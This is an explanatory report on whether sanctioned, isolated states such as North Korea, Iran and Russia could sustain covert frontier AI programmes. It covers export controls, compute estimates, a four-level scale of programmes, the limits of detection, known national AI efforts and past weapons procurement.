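# How closed states sustain covert frontier AI programmes under sanctions and isolation

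## What would count as a covert frontier AI programme in a closed state?

A closed state restricts contact with the outside world, and sanctions have cut it off from much trade, finance and research. Some closed states have still built their own nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and computers. They sustained the weapons programmes by buying supplies secretly, protecting specialists and giving the programmes first claim on the national budget. It is much less clear whether these methods would also sustain advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which needs large numbers of scarce chips that go out of date within a few years, and specialists who can keep up with a field that changes every month. The question applies most obviously to North Korea, Iran and Russia. China is a useful comparison because the United States restricts its supply of chips, but it is not isolated.

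No public evidence has surfaced of a covert frontier AI programme in North Korea, Iran or Russia. How strongly this suggests that none exists depends on what counts as such a programme and what traces it would leave.

### Models, chips and FLOP

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers find those numbers by training, in which a computer works through a huge body of text or images, repeatedly comparing the model's predictions with the real data and adjusting the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less calculation per answer, though a popular service must produce many answers. *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, counts research as a third use of computing. It also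 separates the computing a developer uses from the computing it owns, so a state that rents chips abroad would use a lot of computing without owning any of it.

"Compute" means either processing power or the total number of calculations that a job takes. The unit for the total is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. For a training run it comes from a simple product:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × seconds × fraction of peak speed achieved

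AI chips are processors built to do a lot of arithmetic in parallel, and the usual reference is the H100, made by the American firm Nvidia. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers. A thousand of them running for 30 days at 40% of that speed would perform about 2 × 10^24 operations. Ten thousand could do the same work in three days if it divided perfectly among them, but in practice it would take slightly longer.

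Analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million. Epoch AI warns that this method relies on paper specifications and that real performance can differ. This probably matters more for a sanctioned buyer than for Google, because a mixed lot of poorly connected chips could perform well below its nominal total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

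### Who restricts whom

Sanctions are legal bans or limits on trade, finance or cooperation with a state, firm or person. Export controls require a licence, often refused, to send listed goods or technology to certain countries or users. Roughly, sanctions depend on who the other party is, while export controls depend on what the goods are and where they will end up. In the United States, the Treasury administers most sanctions, and the Commerce Department controls exports of chips.

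Secondary sanctions also let Washington penalise foreigners for certain dealings with Iran, even those with no American connection, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *Treasury Launches New Broad Iran Sanctions Initiative and Expands Secondary Sanctions Risk*. In November 2026 the Treasury sanctioned firms and individuals in India and Turkey for supporting Iran, according to bdnews24's *US slaps sanctions on Indian, Turkish firms and people for aiding Iran* (2026).

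An American rule of November 2026 extends export controls beyond physical shipments to rented computing. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from listed countries access to more than a set amount of processing power. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, and the list includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch. The rule thus places all four states in the same legal category, though their positions otherwise differ widely.

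United Nations Security Council Resolution 2321 has banned scientific and technical cooperation with North Korea since November 2016, but 38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* found that North Korean researchers kept publishing with foreign colleagues, most often Chinese ones.

The UN measures against Iran lapsed under the 2015 nuclear deal and returned at the end of September 2025. Covington's *Reimposition of UN-Mandated Sanctions Against Iran and Additional EU and UK Sanctions* (2025) explains that they bind every UN member and include export controls. China and Russia may not enforce them, since both backed Iran in disputing the legality of their return, as bne IntelliNews' *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation* (2025) reported. Cleary Trade Watch's *U.S. Government Announces Operation Economic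 Outcast Targeting Iran* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the United States also made anyone operating in Iran's technology sector liable to sanctions. A Treasury statement carried in Tulsa Today's *Iranian Regime Insiders Sanctioned* (2026) claims that no Iranian oil remains at sea outside an American naval blockade, but the Treasury is a party to the conflict and has an incentive to present the blockade as complete.

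Russia is the least closed of the three. *Why Russia Has Been So Resilient to Western Export Controls* (Feldstein and Brauer, 2024) describes coordinated measures by the United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan, but also a long list of countries that kept trading with Russia. The pressure has since grown. In November 2026 the European Commission proposed a 22nd package of sanctions, which would cut 60 more Russian banks off from the SWIFT payment-messaging system, as the Israeli outlet Davar reported in *ארה"ב מטילה סנקציות חדשות על איראן*.

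China's case is different because the United States can license sales of advanced chips to it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a Commerce Department rule, moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from presumed refusal to case-by-case licensing. Applicants must name any remote users from countries including North Korea, Iran and Russia, so the American authorities evidently think isolated states could get computing power through Chinese data centres. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in a single quarter of 2026 and then stopped shipping them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Beijing also restricts such imports. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000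 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland.

| State | Who restricts it | What they bar or license | Trading partners that remain | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | UN, United States | Scientific and technical cooperation; advanced US chips, shipped or rented in quantity | China for research; Russia as a buyer of shells | 38 North; Feldstein and Brauer; The Vanguard USA |
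| Iran | UN, EU, Britain, United States | Items under the UN's nuclear and missile resolutions; business with the technology sector; advanced US chips | Chinese refineries, under blockade; intermediaries in the UAE, Turkey and Hong Kong | Covington; Cleary Trade Watch; Tulsa Today; Davar |
| Russia | United States, EU, Britain, Japan | Integrated circuits and other parts with military uses; many financial dealings; advanced US chips | China, India, Turkey, the UAE | Feldstein and Brauer; Davar |
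| China | Chiefly the United States | Nvidia's newest chips; licences for the H200 class and for large-scale renting | Most of the world, the United States included | Bureau of Industry and Security; The Straits Times; National Law Review |

### Four levels of programme

The term "AI programme" can mean anything from an office with a chatbot account to a national laboratory, so it helps to sort programmes by what the state itself does.

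1. The state uses foreign AI services. The model runs on a foreign company's computers, and the state has neither the weights nor any need for AI chips. The company can end the access whenever it identifies the user.
2. The state adapts open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It needs some hardware to run and adjust them, but nobody can take the model back. The model's basic ability depends on what foreign developers choose to publish.
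3. The state trains its own models below the frontier. It now needs enough chips for full training runs, as well as data and people who know how to conduct such runs.
4. The state trains at the frontier, producing general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability reached anywhere at the time.

Only level 4 is a frontier programme in the strict sense. The location of the chips does not affect the level, so a state that trained its own model on rented machines in a third country would be at level 3 or 4, depending on the result. A state that uses distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is at level 2 if it adjusts a downloaded model and at level 3 if it trains a new model from scratch.

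The legal barriers do not rise evenly from one level to the next. The American rule of November 2026 removed the separate export-control category for AI model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). At level 2, American chip controls therefore restrict the machines that run a model much more than the model itself, although sanctions may still bar a company from dealing with the user.

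A programme at a low level may also be dangerous. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce agreements on AI, points out that the compute required for dangerous capabilities may fall over time. A programme could stay at level 3 indefinitely and still acquire abilities that alarmed people when only the leading laboratories had them.

### Why the frontier moves

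"Frontier" refers to the best AI that exists at the time, so a model that led the world three years ago is no longer a frontier model, even though it can still do everything it did then. Nuclear weapons are not defined this way, and a fission bomb of a 1950s design still counts as one.

The world's computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months, according to a trend Epoch AI fitted to quarterly chip sales, as relayed in FeedBagel's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. If that trend holds, a state that assembles 10,000 H100-equivalents and then cannot add to them would see its share of world capacity fall to less than a third of its initial level after one year, about an eleventh after two, and less than a hundredth after four. A generation of chips has stayed in use for training frontier models for roughly four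 years, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*. To keep pace, a closed state would therefore have to multiply its stock and replace it at the same time.

This is only a proxy. The world total includes chips used to answer consumers' questions, and better training methods let a developer do more with the same hardware. A state could therefore fall behind in chips faster than in capability, but it would still need some way to make up for a gap in chips that grows every year.

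### Three kinds of secrecy

A covert programme is one whose existence, scale or purpose the state hides. In the plainest case, the state does not acknowledge the programme, its data centres or its staff. But a state can also announce a civilian AI programme and conceal the military work done on the same machines. Or it can acknowledge a programme and conceal only its suppliers, because the chips were obtained in breach of export controls.

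China may be an example of an otherwise visible programme with hidden suppliers. Chinese developers publish the weights of their leading models. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* reports that researchers found numerical patterns in those weights suggesting that the developers had trained the models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. The evidence is indirect, but it agrees with earlier claims by American officials. Whether hidden suppliers make a whole programme covert depends partly on how the term is defined. They do if they also hide the programme's scale, which they usually will, because outsiders who cannot count the chips can only guess at its size.

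Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks that correspond closely to the three kinds of concealment. Inspectors, cameras and repeat runs of declared work can expose forbidden uses at a known site. Following chips from the factory onwards can expose illicit supply. Finding an undeclared site takes satellites, power records and informants, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect this task to become unworkable first as facilities get smaller. Their analysis assumes an international agreement with inspection rights, and outsiders have far fewer of these methods available in a closed state that has signed no such agreement.

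### What public evidence can reach

Level 4 should leave the most physical evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, which must come from a grid or a generating plant. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite surveillance reliable for facilities above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and doubtful below that. Satellites could therefore miss a cluster more than ten times the size of the American threshold for rented computing. Even when a building is visible, the images may reveal little about what its computers are doing. Splitting the training across many small sites would make inspection harder still, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), although whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still expose it.

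The best evidence for level 3 is the model itself. If a state releases its model, outsiders can test it and look for signs of its origin in the weights. An announcement alone does not distinguish level 3 from level 2, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether the state trained the model itself or renamed a foreign open-weight one.

Adapting a downloaded model can take too few machines to show up in satellite images, and the use of a foreign service is visible mainly to the company that provides it. Research papers provide a little evidence. 38 North counted 161 North Korean publications potentially involving AI between 2017 and 2023, which placed the country 145th of 160. It cautioned that the number of papers need not match technical ability and that its database left out North Korea's domestic journals. Such papers document interests and foreign contacts, but any statement about capability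 drawn from them is an inference.

A lack of public evidence is therefore some evidence against a programme at level 4, but almost none at levels 1 and 2. Even at level 4 the public record has large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, looking only for large facilities, had located the sites of 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and the other 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known firms and unknown owners. Most of those chips probably sit in ordinary data centres that nobody has catalogued. They make a hidden programme possible but are not evidence that one exists.

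## What AI programmes do North Korea, Iran and Russia have today?

Of the three states, only Russia has publicly shown that it can train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and its models are below the frontier. North Korea and Iran appear to adapt models that foreign developers have published and to train their own small models for narrow tasks such as recognising faces. That puts Russia at level 3 and the other two at level 2.

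Nearly all the evidence comes from sources with a stake in what it shows. State media report successes and leave out failures, and companies want customers. South Korea's intelligence service and the Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a think tank attached to it, have a professional interest in threats from the North. The most useful evidence is often a detail disclosed for another purpose, such as the list of equipment in a research paper.

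### North Korea's institutes and its chatbot

North Korea began working on AI before its present isolation. 38 North's *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) dates the country's Eunbyul program, which plays the board game Go, to 1998. Choi Hyun-kyu, who studies North Korean science at a South Korean state institute, told a forum in May 2026 that the North's Go software won several world competitions and that its lead developers now work in defence science. The South Korean newspaper 머니투데이 reported his remarks in *세계대회 휩쓸었던 PC바둑 개발자도 있다...북한 AI 기술에 '깜짝'* (2026).

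Most of North Korea's published AI research comes from Kim Il Sung University, the State Academy of Sciences and the University of Science. The most visible group is the AI Technology Research Institute at Kim Il Sung University. KBS World's *Bắc Triều Tiên cử các chuyên gia trong lĩnh vực trí tuệ* summarises a July 2025 interview with the institute's director, Kim Kwang-hyok, in Choson Sinbo, the newspaper of a pro-Pyongyang association of Koreans in Japan. Kim said the institute's Ryongma program translates between Korean and seven other languages and has come with North Korean smartphones since 2021. He also said the institute was now working seriously on generative AI.

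By May 2026, according to Choi, the institute was developing a system called Ryongma 1.0 with ChatGPT as its model. That October, it exhibited a system in Pyongyang under a different name, "AI Service System 1.0, Fountain of Wisdom". This may be the same project renamed, but nobody has confirmed it. Tom's Hardware's *North Korea shows off new 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot* dates the exhibition to 19 to 30 October and names the institute's partner as Phurunhanul Trading, which also sells smartphones. State television broadcast a demonstration on 17 November. INSS considers this the first time North Korea has shown outsiders a named generative chatbot at work.

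A classifier sorts each question by type, and the chatbot's language model answers only those labelled a "factual knowledge question". A notice on the screen tells users to ask only about science and technology, forbids "socio-political" and "uncultured" questions, and makes users responsible for any misuse. New Atlas' *North Korea launches its own chatbot known as Fountain of Wisdom*, which relays 38 North's analysis of the broadcast, reports that the system most likely runs on a closed domestic network.

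A banner at the exhibition described the chatbot as a generative model in "our style", the usual North Korean phrase for something developed at home. INSS doubts this. Its Issue Brief 919, published on 26 November 2026, concluded that the developers had probably imported a foreign open-weight model and modified it, as 박 (2026) reported for ZDNet Korea in *INSS "북한 AI '지혜의 샘', 해외모델 개조했을 것"*. One reason is that the only models INSS could confirm North Korean researchers had trained themselves were small ones that assist handwriting recognition (it presumably means language models, since its other reports credit them with face and speech systems). The researchers had used between one and four old Nvidia graphics cards, and INSS estimates that training a conversational model on four such cards would take decades.

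A rough calculation supports that estimate. A Titan XP, one of these cards, performs about 1.2 × 10^13 operations a second at ordinary 32-bit precision. Four of them running at 40% of that speed would complete about 6 × 10^20 FLOP in a year. A thousand H100s can perform 2 × 10^24 FLOP in a month, which would take the four cards more than 3,000 years. Training a small and fairly weak chatbot might need only a few times 10^22 FLOP, but that would still take them decades.

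The second argument concerns the filter. An open-weight model from abroad was trained on a great deal of foreign text, including South Korean web pages, and further training on North Korean material does not erase what it learned. INSS therefore interprets the classifier and the notice as barriers to knowledge that the authorities do not want users to reach. This is weaker evidence than the hardware because, as INSS concedes, a government as restrictive as North Korea's might put the same barriers around a model it had trained itself.

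38 North independently reached a similar conclusion and suggested Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen as possible bases. Experts who spoke to Radio Free Asia added Meta's Llama, according to Albeu's *North Korea launches its first AI chatbot, strictly limiting its use*. All of them worked from television footage and published papers, so the identity of the base model is a guess. It is much safer to infer that some foreign model was used, but this has not been established either.

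INSS also thinks propaganda influenced the timing. The ruling Workers' Party had declared AI an emerging industry at its ninth congress in February 2026, and the chatbot gave the government an achievement to present in the first year of its new five-year plan. But the organisers left it off their list of the exhibition's ten best products, which may mean it does not yet work very well. INSS expects schools and universities to receive the chatbot, probably only for science and engineering.

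### The chips in North Korean papers

The best public evidence about North Korea's hardware comes from its own scientists, because researchers who publish in international journals normally describe the equipment they used. INSS has been collecting these descriptions. Kim Min-jung, who directs its centre for advanced technology strategy, reviewed AI papers published between 2023 and 2026 for a June 2026 report. 羅 (2026), in *語音合成至人臉辨識！北韓瘋「發展AI」 避制裁使用輝達骨灰級顯卡*, summarised her findings for the Taiwanese outlet ETtoday. The November brief added details about two of the papers.

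| Chip | Year of release | What North Korean researchers reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Titan XP | 2017 | Four cards, in a 2022 paper from Kim Il Sung University | 박 |
| Nvidia Tesla P100 | 2016 | One card, in a 2025 paper from the State Academy of Sciences' mathematics institute | 박; 羅 |
| Nvidia GeForce RTX 2070 | 2018 | Used as training equipment | 박; 羅 |
| Qualcomm Snapdragon 820 | 2016 | A smartphone processor, used in AI research | 羅 |

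Some press accounts of INSS's work give the third card as an "RTX 2700", which is almost certainly an error for the RTX 2070. Nvidia has never sold an RTX 2700, and both of the 2026 reports have the RTX 2070. INSS also says the card went on sale ten months after the UN Security Council banned the supply of computer parts to North Korea in December 2017 (Resolution 2397), which matches the RTX 2070's release in October 2018. Parameter's *North Korea Uses NVIDIA GPUs to Advance AI Research* also attributes some of the work to a "Pyongyang Lee University", which is probably a mistranslation of the University of Science.

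This hardware is very modest. The four Titan XPs together amount to at most about a tenth of one H100, and the RTX 2070 is a gaming card. 羅 reports that Kim Min-jung found the equipment adequate for repeated experiments in face recognition, speech synthesis, intonation recognition and tracking objects in video. She thought the Snapdragon was the most revealing item, because a team that tests its software on a phone processor is trying to make it run on small devices outside the laboratory. She also thought the cards had probably come through second-hand markets or third countries.

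The papers show only the minimum that North Korea has. Scientists name the equipment they used for a particular experiment, which may not be the best they have, and weapons laboratories have no reason to publish. Researchers also have an incentive not to mention newer chips, since each one would be evidence of a sanctions breach. Kim Min-jung concluded that North Korea has at least laboratory-class servers and consumer graphics cards, but that the papers do not show that it has built large-scale AI infrastructure.

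INSS went further in November, judging that North Korea can now produce conversational AI without high-performance chips. It argued that governments will have to rethink sanctions that focus on keeping chips out, because export controls do not cover open-weight models. The first claim is reasonable if "produce" means adapting a foreign model. 38 North notes that some open-weight models run on an ordinary PC, though with lower-quality answers, while the larger ones need stronger hardware. Chip controls could therefore limit the quality of a North Korean chatbot even if they fail to prevent one.

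Beyond its hardware limits, North Korea is short of data and energy. *김정은 시대 북한의 사이버-AI 국가전략* (윤, 2025), a South Korean journal article, finds that the state is developing AI deliberately as part of its national strategy, but that it lacks energy and its closed domestic network leaves it short of data. Choi is more positive, calling North Korea a resource-constrained fast follower with competent mathematicians and skill at shrinking foreign algorithms and putting them to use. His examples include programs that identify crop pests and a weather-forecasting system whose developers claim to have cut errors by 20 to 30%, though he says outsiders still need to verify such performance claims.

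### Weapons, hacking and surveillance in North Korea

North Korea's political backing for military AI is much clearer than the technical details of its work. A five-year defence plan that the party congress approved in February 2026 calls for unmanned weapons equipped with AI. In September, Kim Jong Un toured munitions factories and called for AI and automation to help modernise weapons, according to state media accounts relayed in Reddy (2026), *Kim Jong Un inspects weapons factories, calls for AI and automation upgrades*. South Korea's intelligence service then told a parliamentary committee on 29 October that the North had created a new body to direct the development of defence AI. Yoo Young-ha, a People Power Party lawmaker, relayed the claim to reporters, as is usual after such hearings, according to 송 (2026), *국정원 "北, 국방 AI 기술 육성 총괄조직 신설"*. The claim fits the defence plan, but nobody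 outside the service can check it.

North Korea has claimed for some time to use AI in drones. In May 2026 it claimed for the first time to have put AI into the guidance of its tactical cruise missiles, the Israeli site Kikar HaShabbat reported. South Korea's military confirmed that the missile tests took place, but this does not establish that the missiles used AI. Yang Uk, a military analyst at the Asan Institute in Seoul, took the claim to mean that AI identifies the target and steers the missile towards it. Researchers at the Korea Institute for National Unification thought that engineers had upgraded an existing digital navigation system to lock on to targets automatically using data sent in real time.

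Both readings describe a task that a small model could do. A missile or drone that compares a camera image with stored pictures of a target needs a light, fast program and a processor about as powerful as a phone's, not a large language model. The Snapdragon experiments are therefore relevant to weapons, and the state's claims are at least technically plausible. Albeu also reports that researchers from Kim Chaek University of Technology presented work on spotting small objects in aerial images at a conference in Russia in June. Kim Min-jung sees uses for this work in drone reconnaissance and satellite image analysis.

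In the newspaper column *North Korea's AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence*, Kim Sang-bae, a political scientist at Seoul National University, argues that these limited systems should be taken seriously. He accepts that North Korea cannot develop cutting-edge models but argues that it does not need them, because modest AI can have large effects once an army fits it into its existing weapons. He points to demonstrations in October 2026 of light AI models in drones, rocket launchers and cruise missiles. His general argument is sound, but North Korea ran the demonstrations itself, and a staged demonstration against a known target is a poor test of automatic target recognition.

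38 North reports that North Korean scientists have also applied machine learning to wargames, which are computer simulations of battle. This could help officers plan, but a paper about a simulation is not proof that the army uses it.

Outsiders have their best view of North Korea's hacking, because security companies can examine the tools and traces that hackers leave behind. 38 North's *North Korea's Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* describes reports of a new unit, Research Center 227, under the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the country's main foreign intelligence agency. The centre appears to be near the universities that train the hackers, and to bring skills acquired abroad into domestic development. Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools for Cyberattacks, Report Says* (2026) covers an August 2026 finding by the South Korean security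 company Genians. Genians said that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, had set up software to run language models on its own machines and search collections of documents with them. If Genians is right, this is the firmest evidence of level 2 activity inside the North Korean state, because it rests on traces of the software rather than on a broadcast, as the evidence for the chatbot does.

North Korean hackers also use foreign AI services (level 1). In October 2026, Microsoft said one group now relies on AI for everyday work, from gathering information on targets to writing and correcting malicious code, according to VOA's *북한 해킹조직, SI 활용 일상화…사이버 공격 고도화 우려*. INSS reviewed Microsoft's findings and said it knew of no confirmed case of AI carrying out a whole North Korean operation by itself.

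North Korea uses the same face and speech research for surveillance at home. According to MLex's *North Korea's AI research heightens cyber risks, South Korean institute warns* (2025), INSS reported in November 2025 that North Korean developers had concentrated on lightweight algorithms for recognising faces, tracking several moving objects at once and analysing accents, all designed for places with little power and data. Choi says some classrooms already use facial recognition to judge students' emotions and attention. 38 North expects the state to extend its monitoring with such tools, but the papers alone do not show how many cameras run this software.

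This evidence places North Korea at level 2 for language models. It trains some narrow models from scratch, which technically meets the definition of level 3, but a face recogniser trained on one graphics card is far from a general-purpose model. 38 North knows of no large data centre in the country, which is strong evidence against level 4 but only slight evidence against level 3, because satellites could easily miss a cluster of a thousand H100s. The chatbot is stronger evidence against level 3, since a state that had secretly trained a good model of its own would probably have exhibited something better, unless it wanted to keep that model hidden.

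### Iran

Iran's AI programme has had the Supreme Leader's support since November 2021, when Ali Khamenei said that the country should become one of the world's ten leading powers in AI. The office of the vice-president for science and technology took charge of the main civilian project, a national AI platform, and worked on it with researchers at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. Officials showed a prototype in March 2025 and said that it used open-source components and would keep working if Iran lost its connection to the global internet.

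Iran can keep the second promise, which is about control over access, by running a downloaded model on domestic servers, without training one in Iran. The country's private developers have also openly built on downloaded models. For example, the Iranian company Part AI published Dorna, a Persian chatbot model, in 2024 and stated that it was built on Meta's Llama 3. Iranian researchers have also trained small Persian language models from scratch, but these analyse text and cannot hold a general conversation.

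Iran's publicly known hardware is small. Its best-known supercomputer, Simorgh, opened at Amirkabir University of Technology in 2021 with a stated speed of 0.56 petaflops (5.6 × 10^14 operations a second) on the high-precision arithmetic that scientists use. Roughly ten H100s could match that. Officials have since planned a national GPU farm, a shared pool of AI chips for universities and companies. Iranian governments often announce technology projects well before they finish them, so the farm should not count as capacity until there is evidence that it is running.

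American and Israeli attacks damaged Iran's national platform in 2026. Iran announced in June that it would rebuild, but this does not show that it has the chips it would need. The size of the setback depends on what the attacks destroyed. If the platform used open-weight models, its developers could download them again or restore them from a single disk. Iran would have to smuggle in replacements for any advanced chips it lost, and the specialists who ran the system may be even harder to replace.

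Iran's military claims, like North Korea's, deserve caution. Iranian state media have credited several weapons with AI, including the Abu Mahdi, a naval cruise missile that entered service in 2023. The evidence for police uses is better. A UN fact-finding mission reported in March 2025 that the authorities had used drones to watch for women breaking the compulsory dress code and had installed facial recognition software at the entrance to Amirkabir University. The mission drew on witnesses and documents and, unlike state media, had no interest in promoting Iran's weapons. Such systems need cameras, databases and fairly small models, which Iran could sustain without many advanced chips.

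The best estimate for Iran is level 2, though this is less certain than the estimate for North Korea. Iran has more researchers and much wider contact with the outside world than North Korea, so it would have had a better chance of reaching level 3 before the war. But nobody has published a large Iranian model that outsiders could test.

### Russia

Russia's main AI developers are companies that advertise their models openly. Sber, a majority state-owned bank, launched its GigaChat chatbot in 2023. Yandex, which runs the country's leading search engine, develops the YandexGPT family of models. Both companies have published the weights of some of their models, so outsiders can examine much of what they have built.

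In 2025 Yandex disclosed that it had built the larger version of YandexGPT 5 by further training the weights of Alibaba's Qwen on its own data, rather than training a model from scratch. This is level 2 work, though on a much larger scale than anything known in North Korea. Yandex trained a smaller version of YandexGPT 5 itself. T-Bank, a Russian bank, has also built its models on Qwen.

Sber says it trained its largest open model, GigaChat 3 Ultra, from scratch. It released a preview in November 2025. The model has 702 billion parameters but uses only about 36 billion of them for each piece of text, so it takes much less computation to train and run than its size suggests. Its design closely follows the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model. Copying a published design is ordinary practice, and the developer still has to do all the training, most of which it could avoid by starting from someone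 else's weights. If Sber's account is right, GigaChat 3 puts Russia at level 3.

The hardware makes that account believable. By the end of 2021 Yandex had three supercomputers with about 3,800 Nvidia A100s between them, and Sber's Christofari Neo had about 800 more. The A100 is the generation before the H100 and has a little under a third of its speed on Epoch AI's measure, so these machines together come to about 1,400 H100-equivalents. The usual rule of thumb for the cost of training a language model is:

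total FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens of training text

If Sber had used 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), a typical amount for a model of this kind, the training would have taken about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Christofari Neo alone, running at 40% of its peak speed on 16-bit numbers, would have needed around eight months. Sber may well have had newer chips too, but it would not have needed thousands of them to train this model.

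By the same figures, Russia is far from the frontier. Its known machines of 2021 amount to about one ten-thousandth of the more than 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide. Russian companies have good reason to hide later purchases, but these would have to be about a hundred times as large as the 2021 total to raise that share to 1%. Test scores reported by developers are less dependable. Russian companies often cite MERA, a set of Russian-language tests that Sber helped to create, but a model can lead on it without being close to the best foreign systems at mathematics or programming. The choices of Yandex and T-Bank are better evidence. Both had money, engineers and a protected home market, yet both decided that a free Chinese model was a better starting point than anything they could train themselves at that size.

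Russia conceals its military AI work. The defence ministry created an AI department in 2022 and has released little about what it does. Most of the detail comes from Ukraine, which is a party to the war but can take captured weapons apart. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in June 2025 that a Russian attack drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself, using an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer module made for robots. The evidence for the module is stronger than the evidence for autonomy, because an investigator can photograph a module but has to infer how the drone behaves in flight. In either case, the drone depends on a compact model and a cheap imported chip, so Russia could keep building such weapons even if GigaChat fell further behind.

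## How have sanctioned states kept nuclear, missile and computer programmes running?

Sanctioned states have relied on imported parts for decades, much as Russia's V2U drone relies on its Nvidia module, and some later made most of what they needed at home. Three practices recur in their programmes. The states make purchases in secret, they train, pay and guard specialists and keep them on the same problem for decades, and they give the programmes first claim on the budget, materials and foreign currency.

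With these supports, North Korea built nuclear weapons and Iran enriched uranium on an industrial scale. Libya bought from the same black-market network as both countries, but gave up its programme with much of the equipment unused. The Soviet Union attempted something closer to AI when it copied American computers while the Americans kept improving them. It built a working computer industry, but it stayed years out of date.

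### North Korea's weapons

North Korea has been buying weapons technology abroad for about 50 years. *Shopping For Mass Destruction* (Salisbury, 2024), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, cites declassified CIA assessments that describe two bursts of buying in the West, in the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. Both took place despite CoCom, the committee through which Western governments agreed which goods to withhold from communist states.

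The reactor at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site, has a simple, old design that probably needed few imports. The equipment for extracting plutonium from its spent fuel was harder to get, and the Soviet Union and China were apparently unwilling to provide it. North Korean buyers therefore approached West German companies in the early 1980s. The American government detected the attempt, and by November 1984 West German officials suspected the goods were for a plutonium plant. The programme continued nonetheless, and North Korea tested its first nuclear device, which used plutonium, in October 2006.

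Diplomats did some of the buying. Yun Ho-jin joined North Korea's mission to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate in Vienna, in 1986 and built a network of contacts in Europe. After North Korea left the agency in 1994, he set up a trading company in Beijing. The UN did not sanction the company until 2009.

Uranium offers a second route to a bomb. Centrifuges spin uranium gas at very high speed to separate out the lighter form of the metal that a weapon needs. Around 2000, the network run by A. Q. Khan, a leading scientist in Pakistan's enrichment programme, supplied North Korea with about two dozen centrifuges and gave it access to Pakistani workshops. A bomb programme needs thousands of centrifuges, but two dozen gave North Korean engineers something to copy. In 2010 North Korea showed foreign visitors a large enrichment plant. Outsiders believe it makes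 its own centrifuges with mostly imported machine tools. By 2013 the physicist R. Scott Kemp thought it was well on the way to doing without foreign supplies.

Importing machine tools gave North Korea much more independence than importing finished parts would have. A country with the tools can make its own parts for years instead of repeatedly buying them, as long as the design stays the same.

North Korea's missile programme began with Soviet Scuds, short-range missiles that it obtained from Egypt, took apart and enlarged. Specialists from the collapsing Soviet Union allegedly helped in the early 1990s. When North Korea first tested an intercontinental missile in 2017, some experts argued that the engines must have come from Russia or Ukraine. Salisbury finds no clear evidence of such shipments and attributes the recent missiles largely to domestic designs that built on decades of foreign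 technology.

A domestically designed missile can still contain many foreign electronic parts. Conflict Armament Research, a group that traces weapons, examined the wreckage of one North Korean missile that Russia fired at Ukraine and found 290 imported components. More than three-quarters came from the United States. More than three-quarters of the components that investigators could date were made between 2021 and 2023, so the purchasing networks were delivering recent goods through the pandemic. Later press reports suggested that some of the apparently European and Japanese parts were counterfeit. An expert whom Salisbury interviewed thought Western goods were useful to the missile programme but not essential.

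Much of the public evidence about these purchases comes from a UN Panel of Experts that monitored the sanctions from 2009 and published its last report, *Report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1874 (2009)*, in 2024. According to Salisbury, a 2024 Panel report listed 60 types of item that the ballistic missile programme needs and identified 23 that North Korea had tried to buy abroad between 2018 and 2023. The report found that the country had become more self-sufficient in airframes, metal casings and launch vehicles but still imported special steels, aluminium and the better grades of carbon fibre. North Korea may have sought some of the other 37 items abroad too, since the Panel could count only the attempts that somebody had noticed. Russia vetoed the renewal of the Panel's mandate in March 2024, and 38 North's *UN Panel of Experts* (2024) described the end of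 its reports as a serious loss for anyone who studies the sanctions.

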